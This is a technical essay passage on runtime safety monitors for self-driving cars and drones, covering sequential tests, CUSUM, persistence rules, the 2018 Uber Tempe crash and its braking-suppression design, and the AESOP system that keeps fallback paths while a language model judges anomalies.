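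A single image of an amber light isn't enough to apply these rules, because the 43 m figure is valid only if the amber phase has just begun. But if the monitor remembers only one step and the camera misses the light in the last frame before the change, green(t−1) is false and neither rule about the change applies. Storing the last colour the camera detected, and when, would make the monitor more robust.

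In 100 simulated runs at target speeds of up to 70 km/h, the car broke no traffic-light rules, and the monitor reacted within 40 to 65 ms. The runs used a manual driving system in place of the self-driving software, so they don't show how well the monitor would correct a faulty planner. In a separate test, the monitor recognised the right light at every distance up to 76 m, but within 25 m it also treated lights for other lanes as relevant.

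This monitor reviews a sequence without waiting, because the earlier colour is already recorded. A monitor has to wait only when it needs evidence from plans the planner hasn't issued yet.

Some rules can't be checked this way without a time limit. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use monitors that return "true" if no future events could break the rule, "false" if none could satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A rule that the car must eventually move off can never get a "false" verdict, because the car might still move later. To detect stalled progress, the designer has to set a limit, such as moving off within ten seconds of the road clearing.

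### Wald's sequential test

When single verdicts are unreliable, the monitor has to combine them. For example, a judge might check plans ten times a second, flagging 88% of bad plans and 30% of good ones. Yu and colleagues measured roughly these flag rates for the decision model Jev, counting a plan as bad if it didn't match the planner's explanation.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that decides after each observation whether to stop or to collect another. It works like this for the judge:

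1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each verdict adds the logarithm of a ratio, the verdict's probability if the planner is faulty divided by its probability if the planner is sound. A flag adds ln(0.88/0.30) = 1.08, and a clear verdict adds ln(0.12/0.70) = −1.76.
3. If the score reaches an upper limit, the test declares a fault. If it reaches a lower limit, the test declares the planner sound. Otherwise it waits for the next verdict.

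The limits depend on the error rates the designer accepts. For a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a fault, the limits are ln(0.99/0.001) = 6.90 and ln(0.01/0.999) = −4.60. Seven flags or three clear verdicts in a row would end the test.

Veeravalli and Banerjee give Wald's identity, which we can use to calculate the average length of the test. Under this identity, the expected final score equals the expected number of verdicts times the average score per verdict. For a faulty planner, the average score per verdict is 0.88 × 1.08 − 0.12 × 1.76 = 0.74, so the test takes about nine verdicts. For a sound planner, it is −0.91, and the test takes about five. The true average lengths are slightly higher because the score usually overshoots the limit.

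Wald's test assumes that the planner has been either faulty or sound from the start, but a planner on the road may work well for hours and then go wrong. The monitor could restart the test each time the planner passes. However, if each test takes five verdicts and one test in 1,000 gives a false alarm, there would be a false alarm about every eight minutes.

### CUSUM and the delay it needs

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, looks for a change at an unknown time. E. S. Page developed it for quality control. It uses the same scores as Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero:

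W_new = max(0, W_old + score of the latest verdict)

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. A short run of verdicts shows how the total behaves:

| Verdict | Score | Total W |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | −1.76 | 0 |
| Flag | +1.08 | 1.08 |
| Clear | −1.76 | 0 |
| Flag | +1.08 | 1.08 |
| Flag | +1.08 | 2.15 |
| Flag | +1.08 | 3.23 |
| Clear | −1.76 | 1.46 |
| Flag | +1.08 | 2.54 |

Without the floor at zero, hours of good driving would build up a large negative total, and a new fault would have to cancel it before the alarm could sound.

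*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a simple way to set the threshold. The average number of verdicts before a false alarm is at least e^h. Ten hours contain 360,000 plans, so allowing one false alarm in that time requires h = ln(360,000) = 12.8. Once the planner becomes faulty, the total rises by an average of 0.735 per verdict, which gives an approximate delay of

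ln(plans between false alarms) / information per verdict = 12.8 / 0.735 = 17 plans

The information per verdict, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average score while the planner is faulty. It measures how well one verdict separates faulty planners from sound ones. Seventeen plans take about 1.7 seconds, including 0.1 seconds for the last verdict. The formula becomes more accurate as false alarms become rarer. The same paper gives an upper bound on the average delay, which is 19 plans here.

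Because the delay grows with the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only about three plans:

| Average time between false alarms | Plans needed | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1 hour | 14 | 1.4 |
| 10 hours | 17 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 hours | 24 | 2.4 |

According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for any given limit on false alarms. The proof assumes that the verdicts are independent and the flagging rates are known.

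Even this minimum is too long for many hazards. Of the roads in the earlier table, the monitor has more than 1.7 seconds only on the motorway with a 200 m view. At 30 km/h in the city, it has 1.65 seconds on a dry road, slightly too short even for the average delay. In the stalled-van example, it has 0.32 seconds, enough for three verdicts, and a rule that acted on three flags in a row would stop a sound planner about every five seconds. CUSUM is better suited to faults that develop slowly, such as drift.

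A more accurate judge needs fewer plans. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 81% of bad plans and 9% of good ones in the same tests, so each verdict carries about twice as much information and nine plans are enough. But each verdict takes 3.75 seconds, so the alarm would come about 4.5 seconds after the first bad plan, even with enough copies of the model running in parallel.

### When successive verdicts share an error

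The 1.7-second figure depends on each verdict being new evidence. But successive plans come from nearly the same images, so the judge may repeat an error. The repeated flags then raise the total without adding much evidence.

In an extreme case, suppose verdicts come in groups of five identical ones. Just three flagged groups in a row would then push a sound planner's total past 12.8. Each group has a 30% chance of being flagged, so false alarms would come about every 26 seconds instead of every ten hours. To restore the ten-hour interval, the monitor would have to count each group as one verdict. It would then need about 15 groups to detect a fault, which would raise the detection delay from 1.7 to 7.6 seconds.

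Missed detections can repeat too, and the total then stays near zero however long the monitor waits.

Veeravalli and Banerjee describe Tze Leung Lai's extension of CUSUM to dependent observations. Its detection delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rare. The method scores each verdict by its probability given the earlier ones, so a repeated flag counts for less if the judge tends to repeat itself. The designer therefore has to measure how verdicts depend on each other, using whole sequences with a correct label for every plan.

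### Requiring several flags in a row

A persistence rule is easier to build. It raises an alarm after a set number of consecutive flags, and any verdict without a flag resets the count. The table shows how it would perform with the 88% and 30% judge if verdicts were independent.

| Flags in a row required | Average time between false alarms | Average plans until a lasting fault triggers the alarm |
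|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 s | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 s | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5.1 s | 3.9 |
| 5 | 59 s | 7.5 |
| 8 | 36 min | 15 |
| 11 | 22 h | 26 |

To keep false alarms below one every ten hours, the persistence rule needs 11 flags in a row and takes an average of 26 plans, compared with at most 19 for CUSUM. The persistence rule is slower because one clear verdict cancels every flag before it, whereas CUSUM subtracts only 1.76 from its running total. Under a three-flag rule, a real warning that stops after two flags also has no effect.

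The test by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, gives a rough check on the assumption that verdicts are independent. Its judge, Qwen3.5-4B, also flagged 88% of bad plans. If its verdicts were independent, the two-flag rule would have had a recall of 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, but the measured recall was 0.60.

Shared errors can't explain the gap, because they would have the opposite effect. If the judge always repeated its verdict, recall would stay at 0.88. If the judge had also flagged the previous plan in 88% of cases, it would have flagged both plans in at least 76% of cases, however the verdicts depended on each other. It must therefore have flagged the previous plans less often, in at most 72% of cases. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because an 88% flagging rate for the previous plan would produce so few double flags only about 1% of the time.

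The most likely reason is that some of the earlier plans were good. The researchers labelled only the newest plan in each sequence, and its mismatch may have just begun. In that case, the two-flag rule may have caught some of the faults one plan later, but the test would still count them as misses. The 0.60 figure may therefore understate the share of lasting faults that the rule eventually detects.

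The judge raised false alarms on 16 of 67 good plans. Requiring two flags cut these to two, and requiring a third removed neither. If the errors had been independent, about four false alarms would have remained with two flags and one with three. Qwen generates its answers with some randomness, which may be why so few errors recurred. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same input could repeat its errors more often, so a designer can't assume that Jev would benefit as much.

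The way researchers measure delay can also favour one rule over another. Bhardwaj and colleagues average the detection time over only the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor can appear faster if it misses the failures that take longest to detect. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this by counting a missed failure as detected at the end of the run.

### When one more plan is worth waiting for

The right number of plans also depends on how soon the harm would occur and how much a needless stop costs. A monitor can weigh these after every verdict. Let p be the probability that the planner is faulty, F the cost of a needless stop, and d the average extra harm from waiting for another plan if the fault is real. With the 88% and 30% judge, one more plan is worth waiting for if

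(1 − p) × 0.70 × F > p × d

The left side is the expected saving. If the planner is sound, which has probability 1 − p, the next verdict has a 70% chance of being clear and preventing a needless stop. The right side is the expected harm from the delay, where d has to allow for the 12% chance that the next verdict wrongly clears a faulty planner and delays braking further.

Suppose the planner has been at fault in one of every 100 scenes of a certain kind, so the odds of a fault start at 1 to 99. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.30, or about 2.9. Let a needless stop carry a penalty of one unit. If the fault is real and the deadline is still far off, waiting carries a penalty of half a unit, because the car will have to brake harder. If waiting would take the car past the deadline, the penalty is 50 units.

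| Flags so far | Probability of a fault | Saving from waiting | Cost of waiting, deadline distant | Cost of waiting, deadline next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 4 | 43% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 21 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 34 |

The monitor should wait for the fifth flag before braking if the deadline is still distant, but brake after one flag at the deadline. A fixed wait, such as the one second in Uber's software before the Tempe crash, doesn't adjust for how close the deadline is.

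The result depends heavily on how common faults are. If only one scene in 360,000 involved a fault, the monitor would need eight flags even at the deadline. The rule also looks only one plan ahead. It treats verdicts as independent, so the monitor would act too soon if the judge repeated its errors.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a similar calculation to find out whether robot monitors were worth having at all. In their simulations, an alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task. They set the cost of a restart at one unit and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1 units. The highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor still pays for itself is

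failures per successful run × share of failures detected × saving per detected failure / cost per false alarm

In one of the two main tests, the monitor that counted steps without progress could lower cost only if its false-alarm rate was below 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.24, or 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.3%, so the robot finished its tasks at a lower cost without it. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a rate below about 3%. When the researchers chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on new data.

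Late alarms were part of the problem. In the same test, the monitor raised its alarms on failed runs at step 133 of 220 on average. Only 34 of the 66 failed runs had a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded, by continuing or by following a scripted recovery. In those 34 runs, the median step for the last such point was 64.

These failures wasted time but caused no damage. Preventing a crash avoids far more harm per detected failure, so more false alarms are acceptable in a car. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Replacing the restart with the scripted recovery reduced the added harm from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. In a car, easing off the accelerator is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so the car can do it after fewer flags.

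### Holding commands until the monitor has checked them

A system can also hold each command briefly and check a sequence of commands before any of them takes effect. Abate and colleagues tried this with a one-tenth-scale car that a person drove by remote control. They delayed the driver's throttle commands by 250 ms so that a safety program could check them first.

The researchers took their rule from the film *Back to the Future*. The car had to be moving at more than 2 m/s when it passed a "clock tower" 2.54 m from the start. Near the start, it could still obey the rule by stopping before the tower. The program repeated these steps:

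1. It predicted every position and speed that the waiting commands could lead to, allowing for uncertain drag.
2. If the car would end up either past the tower at sufficient speed or still able to stop before it, the program applied the first command and stored the rest.
3. If not, it rejected the new commands and applied the ones it had stored at the previous step. The backup controller then took over.

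In the trial, the driver first sent commands that would take the car past the tower fast enough, so the program let the car go beyond the point where it could stop. The driver then sent commands that might have made the car pass too slowly, so the program used the stored commands instead, and the car passed fast enough. Braking alone could not have satisfied the rule at that point, much as a car close to an amber light may have to drive on.

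The published case covers a single scenario, in which the car drove straight ahead. A full-size car at 20 m/s travels 5 m during a 250 ms hold, which would leave 0.07 of the monitor's 0.32 seconds in the van example. Abate and colleagues point out that the method suits controllers that already predict their future commands. A planner that issues a 10-second plan does this with every plan, so a monitor can check that sequence without a hold. Holding helps only when the monitor needs to compare successive plans.

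Holding steering commands is riskier, because the car then corrects an error that has since changed. A simple model of lane keeping shows the effect. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre, and suppose the controller steers back at a speed proportional to the distance it measured T seconds ago:

dy/dt = −k y(t − T)

If kT is at most 0.37, the car returns to the centre without overshooting. Above that, it swings from side to side, and above 1.57 (π/2) the swings grow until the car leaves the lane. The table uses a fairly fast correction, with k at 2 per second, and the 0.27-second steering delay from the remotely driven test vehicle mentioned earlier.

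| Added hold | Total delay T | Size of each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 s | 7% |
| 0.25 s | 0.52 s | 51% |
| More than 0.52 s | More than 0.79 s | Over 100%, so the car becomes unstable |

Gentler steering allows a longer hold. Halving k doubles the delay at which the car becomes unstable, but the car then takes longer to return to the lane centre or steer around an obstacle. Real cars have more complicated dynamics, so the exact limits will differ. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that extra delay can push a robot into situations its training didn't cover, which may cause the errors the monitor is meant to detect.

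It is safer to hold the new plan without interrupting the steering loop. While the monitor reviews that plan, the controller keeps following the last approved one, using fresh measurements of the car's position. The car stays stable in its lane but responds later to new obstacles. The designer can exempt braking commands from the hold so that the car still brakes promptly for a pedestrian, but this would also exempt any needless braking by the planner.

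## The one-second wait in the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to hold back emergency braking for the first second. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

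### How the wait worked

Uber called the wait action suppression. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical volume from the same investigation, describes the rules:

1. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³.
2. It then suppressed any planned braking for one second. In that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator in the driver's seat could take over.
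3. If the hazard remained and the car could still avoid it within the two limits, the car braked as hard as they allowed.
4. If the car could not avoid it within the limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard merely to soften an impact.

Uber said it added the wait because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB gives no count of false alarms, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. Being hit from behind was a real risk. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The records don't show how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

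The third rule could seldom help with a real hazard. The wait began only when the car could no longer avoid the collision within the limits, and a second later a car at 43 mph would be about 19 m closer. Hard braking could follow only if the danger had eased, for instance because the other road user had changed course, and otherwise the car depended on its operator.

The software did not alert the operator when the wait began. According to the NTSB final report, the alert came at the end of the wait, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* places it at the beginning.

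### The last 5.6 seconds

The vehicle's own log gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassified as a vehicle, assumed to be stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle, now expected to continue along the lane to the left |
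| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified as a bicycle, assumed to be stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle, expected to continue along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; emergency recognised and wait begins |
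| 0.2 | 40.5 | Wait ends; alert sounds and gentle slowing is planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car lost speed during the wait because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. The operator looked up about one second before impact, steered 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact might therefore have gained her only a few tenths of a second.

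### What braking at 1.2 seconds could have done

The logged speeds imply that the car travelled about 22.3 m between recognising the emergency and hitting Herzberg. If braking builds up at a constant rate j from an initial speed v₀, the speed and distance after t seconds are

v = v₀ − ½jt²

x = v₀t − jt³/6

With v₀ at 19.3 m/s (43.2 mph) and j at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, the car covers the 22.3 m in 1.24 seconds. By then it is braking at 6.2 m/s², below the permitted 7 m/s², and travelling at 35 mph. The table compares this with faster braking.

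The risks of death below are rough estimates of what each speed means for a pedestrian. They follow the curve in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, for which Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes and estimated the risk of death as 10% at 31.3 mph, 25% at 36.8 mph and 50% at 42.3 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Risk of death |
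|---|---|---|
| None beyond the gentle slowing that took place | 39 mph (63 km/h) | About 1 in 3 |
| Build-up limited to 5 m/s³ | 35 mph (56 km/h) | About 1 in 5 |
| Build-up limited to 20 m/s³, Uber's later limit | 23 mph (37 km/h) | About 1 in 50 |
| Full 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph (28 km/h) | Under 1 in 100 |

These figures are illustrative. They ignore the delay before the brakes respond, which makes the impact speeds too low. They also ignore that the car was already slowing, which makes the speeds too high. Including that slowing would reduce the 35 mph figure to about 30. The calculation also treats Herzberg's position as fixed, although a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

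Police found in tests that the vehicle could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. Braking at that rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car 1.6 m short of her if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But real brakes take time to build up force, and at that speed the car covered 1.6 m in less than a tenth of a second, so the delay would have used up the margin.

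Removing the wait alone would have changed little. Under the fourth rule, the software would have sounded its alert and begun slowing gently one second sooner, but it still wouldn't have braked hard. To lower the impact speed even to the 35 mph in the table, Uber would also have had to allow braking that only softened the impact. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more than either rule, since raising it accounts for another 12 mph. By the end of the wait, even 7 m/s² of braking applied instantly would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

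### Discarding the pedestrian's movement history

The software's late recognition of the danger caused a longer delay than the one-second wait. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a likely goal for its class, such as driving along a lane. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it predicted that an object newly classed as unknown would stay where it was.

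Based on the road widths in the NTSB report, Herzberg walked about 9 m across the road in the 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m a second. At that speed, she would have moved far enough sideways between the lidar entries at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds to suggest that she was crossing. Extending that movement in a straight line would have put her in the car's lane at about the time the car arrived. But the software had dropped most of this evidence by the time it started its one-second wait to verify the hazard, much as a persistence rule drops earlier warnings after one clear verdict.

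Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, but the software still predicted travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It also had no goal for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

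An earlier prediction would have made the wait unnecessary. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 m from the point of impact. Braking within Uber's own limits, it could have stopped in about 42 m, again ignoring brake delay, so the software wouldn't have declared an emergency. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 m away. After a full second of waiting, it would still have had about 54 m left, enough to stop. The actual wait began at 1.2 seconds and used up nearly all the remaining time.

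Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that the car could probably have slowed safely until the uncertainty was resolved, since there was no other traffic. They attribute the uncertainty to conflicting sensors, whereas the log mostly shows the lidar-based classification changing from moment to moment. Their proposal is still sound. If the car had braked gently, at 2 m/s², from 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached the same spot nearly a second later, at about 24 mph. Herzberg would have walked roughly another 1.5 m by then, which might have taken her out of its path.

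### The operator and the disabled brakes

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The estimate is cautious because it seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop. Braking also delays the impact, so the last moment to brake came about a second later than the estimate implies.

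The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per vehicle to one, although people are poor at watching for rare failures in a system that usually works. The Board also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, disputes that the operator was the probable cause and that Uber's part was merely contributing. It argues that investigators tend to blame the person closest to the accident.

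Neither list includes the wait itself. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticized Uber for combining the wait with a design that would not brake solely to make a crash less severe, and for having too few other safeguards.

Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 of the variations, this would have avoided the collision because the slower car gave her time to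 walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. In a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided a pedestrian dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had made these changes to the vehicle:

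- The software no longer suppressed emergency braking. Uber first shortened the wait and checked the effect, then removed it entirely.
- The car could brake hard to soften an impact that it couldn't avoid, and the limit on brake build-up rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- The software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and the two companies settled which braking command would take priority.

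Uber also put a second person back in each vehicle and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

The company then ran sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result supports the changes as a group but doesn't show how much each one contributed. The rerun is also a weak test of how the software would handle other scenes, because Uber already knew how the old version had failed in this one.

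Uber removed the wait, which was meant to prevent needless braking, and told the NTSB that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased at test speeds of up to 25 mph. It gave no rates from before or after the removal, and it had changed the path prediction at the same time, which could have reduced false alarms by itself.

The conditions were also easy. The cars drove a one-mile loop near Uber's offices in Pittsburgh. Associated Press' *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018) reported that they were to run only on weekdays, in daylight and not in bad weather. VentureBeat's *Uber resumes autonomous car testing in San Francisco* (2020) reported that when Uber returned to that city in March 2020, it planned to start with two cars and limit their time on the road to a few weeks.

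Speed is another reason for doubt, because a low rate of false alarms at 25 mph is weak evidence of a low rate at 45 mph, the maximum in the Tempe tests. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from 25 mph but 29 m from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the software can therefore let an object come much closer before it has to decide, and by then its sensors have a better view.

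## Keeping a safe way out while the slow monitor decides

Uber's software did not brake for the hazard during its one-second wait, and by the end of that second the car had no safe response left. Waiting is much less dangerous if the vehicle keeps safe responses available in the meantime. In the main design of this kind, a fast detector detects something unusual and starts a slow model. While the slow model runs, the vehicle moves so that several fallbacks remain possible. The slow model then selects one of them or allows the vehicle to continue.

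In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues built such a system and flew drones with it. They named it AESOP, after the teller of the fable about the tortoise and the hare.

### Measuring how unusual a scene is

AESOP's fast detector doesn't judge danger. It measures how much a scene differs from earlier scenes in which the vehicle worked well:

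1. An object detector turns the camera image into short phrases, such as "a drone on the red box".
2. A small language model turns the phrases into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A program compares this embedding, e, with the stored embedding e_i of each past scene. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge.
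4. The anomaly score s is the highest similarity with its sign reversed. A score above a threshold τ raises the alarm.

s = −max (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖)

If τ is −0.90, a scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.95 and passes. A scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.70 scores −0.70 and raises the alarm.

The program sets τ by scoring each stored scene against all the others and picking the value that 95% of the scores do not exceed. About one ordinary scene in 20 therefore raises an alarm. At ten checks a second, that would be one false alarm every two seconds on average, far too many for a car. Reducing this to one every ten minutes would require a threshold that only one ordinary scene in 6,000 exceeds, and the designer would need many times 6,000 stored scenes to set it reliably.

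The detector can be small. In a test on written descriptions of air-taxi scenes, a model with 110 million parameters classified 93% correctly. GPT-4 got 75% right when it answered in one word and 86% when it wrote out its reasoning. The small model had an advantage because its store of past scenes covered nearly every ordinary object in the test.

Unfamiliar streets, which a car meets all the time, caused more trouble. Sinha and colleagues used simulated driving images with two kinds of misleading object, a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. A detector with 7 billion parameters wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images when the store included ordinary images from the same routes, and 19% when it didn't. For a detector that embedded the image directly, without turning it into words, the rate rose from 5% to 57% because it reacted to streets that merely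 looked new. The text-based results also relied on corrected object lists. With the object detector's raw output, accuracy fell from 94% to 70%.

### Escape paths that start the same way

AESOP's planner uses a receding horizon of T steps. Unlike an ordinary planner, it computes several plans at once. One leads to the goal, and each of the others leads to a recovery region, such as a landing site, where the vehicle can safely remain.

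Two constraints connect these plans. The plan to the goal must share its first step with every recovery plan, so the vehicle never takes a step that rules out all its escapes. The recovery plans must also be identical to one another for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the slow model may take. If uⁱ(k) is the command that recovery plan i gives at step k, then

uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for all recovery plans i and j, and every step k up to K

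The vehicle doesn't yet know which fallback it will need, so for K steps it has to move in a way that suits all of them. A drone with one landing site to the left and another to the right might fly between them and slow down. The full cycle runs as follows:

1. In normal operation, the planner finds a set of fallbacks that it can keep within reach and takes the first step towards the goal.
2. When the detector raises an alarm, the slow model receives a description of the scene and the list of available fallbacks.
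3. At every step of the wait, the planner computes all the plans again and shortens the shared stretch by one step. After k steps, K − k remain.
4. When the answer arrives, the planner follows the chosen recovery plan or returns to normal operation.

The drone slows down in step 3, though no rule requires it to, because a fast-moving drone can't keep two landing sites within reach for long.

### What the theorem guarantees

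Sinha and colleagues proved that the vehicle always stays within its physical limits and can always reach at least one fallback region. If the slow model selects a fallback region, the vehicle reaches it within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

The proof works one step at a time. If a valid set of recovery plans exists now, the rest of each plan is still valid after the vehicle takes the shared first step. The planner can add one more step to the end of each plan because the vehicle can remain in the recovery region, so a valid set of plans also exists at the next step.

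This argument assumes that a valid set of plans exists at the start, the slow model answers within K steps, the vehicle can stay in each recovery region indefinitely, and the planner's model of the vehicle's motion is accurate. The last assumption failed slightly in a real flight. The motion model left out the cushion of air that forms under a drone near the ground, which contributed to a small upward jump just before landing.

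The theorem holds even when the detector or the slow model is wrong. If the detector misses a hazard, the slow model never starts. If the slow model chooses a burning roof as the landing site, the drone lands there. In traffic, a recovery region can also become unsafe, for instance when another car pulls into the lay-by.

In the published algorithm, the detector can start the slow model only during normal operation, so the slow model doesn't consider a second unusual object that appears during the wait. The planner still avoids obstacles it knows about. After a false alarm, the harmless object may still be in view and trigger another alarm straight away. The researchers suggest that the detector could learn from the slow model's answers to prevent this.

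### Five hundred simulated flights

The main test compared three planners in 500 simulated drone flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. The drone counted as recovered if it reached the landing site the language model chose.

| Planner | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Plans an escape only after the answer arrives | 15% |
| Keeps escape plans ready but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

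The second planner kept flying towards its goal while the language model was running, so the chosen site was often out of reach by the time the answer came. Escape plans that didn't allow for this delay were therefore of little use.

The 100% shows that the planner works when the theorem's assumptions hold. It says nothing about whether the chosen sites were right. A separate test covered that question, with written descriptions of unusual air-taxi scenes, some dangerous and some harmless:

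| Model and type of answer | Dangerous scenes caught | Harmless scenes treated as dangerous | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, written reasoning | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4, one word | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

Reasoning helped GPT-4 mainly by reducing the share of dangerous scenes it missed from 35% to 11%. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones should do better, but the table shows what a designer loses by requiring a quick answer.

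### When the answer comes too late

The simulation set K at 1.5 seconds, a figure that the researchers based on another drone study, which had queried GPT-4 with conversational prompts. Their own measurements on the drone's computer were very different:

| Component | Mean time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detector, including object detection | 0.053 | – |
| Planner | 0.023 | 0.019 |
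| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 3.10 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.88 | 3.92 |

The fast stage easily fits a loop that runs ten times a second, but GPT-4's average answer took more than 12 times as long as the simulation allowed. The simulated drone planned only 4 seconds ahead, so an average answer would have arrived about 15 seconds after the plan ended. Setting K two standard deviations above GPT-4's mean response time would make K 26.7 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s covers more than half a kilometre.

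For the real flights, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and measured its delay in 500 trial queries. They set K at 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of the answers to arrive, and extended the plan to 10 seconds. The system worked in every scenario they describe. When another drone occupied the red landing box, the drone diverted to a blue one, and when both were occupied it flew to a holding zone. A keyboard on the ground also triggered the alarm, but GPT-3.5 dismissed the alarm and the drone landed as planned.

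No answer was late in these flights, but this is weak evidence. If 95% of answers meet the time limit, three in a row would all meet it 86% of the time. Over many alarms, about one answer in 20 would be late, breaking the assumption behind the theorem.

At that point the recovery plans diverge, and the vehicle has to take one of them without a decision from the slow monitor. The published algorithm has no step for this case, and the researchers leave to future work whether a program could choose the fallback after a timeout.

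If the slow model's answer is late, the vehicle can use a default fallback chosen in advance. It can still reach this fallback at the end of the K steps, so the physical guarantee still holds, and it only lacks the slow model's judgement. The best default leaves the other options open. A hovering drone can wait for a late answer and then land at either site, and a car that has stopped in a safe place can also wait. With such a default, late answers may matter less than wrong ones. In the tests above, GPT-3.5 missed 18% of dangerous scenes, while only 5% of its answers would be late with a K of 4.3 seconds.

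### Reasoning before the alarm

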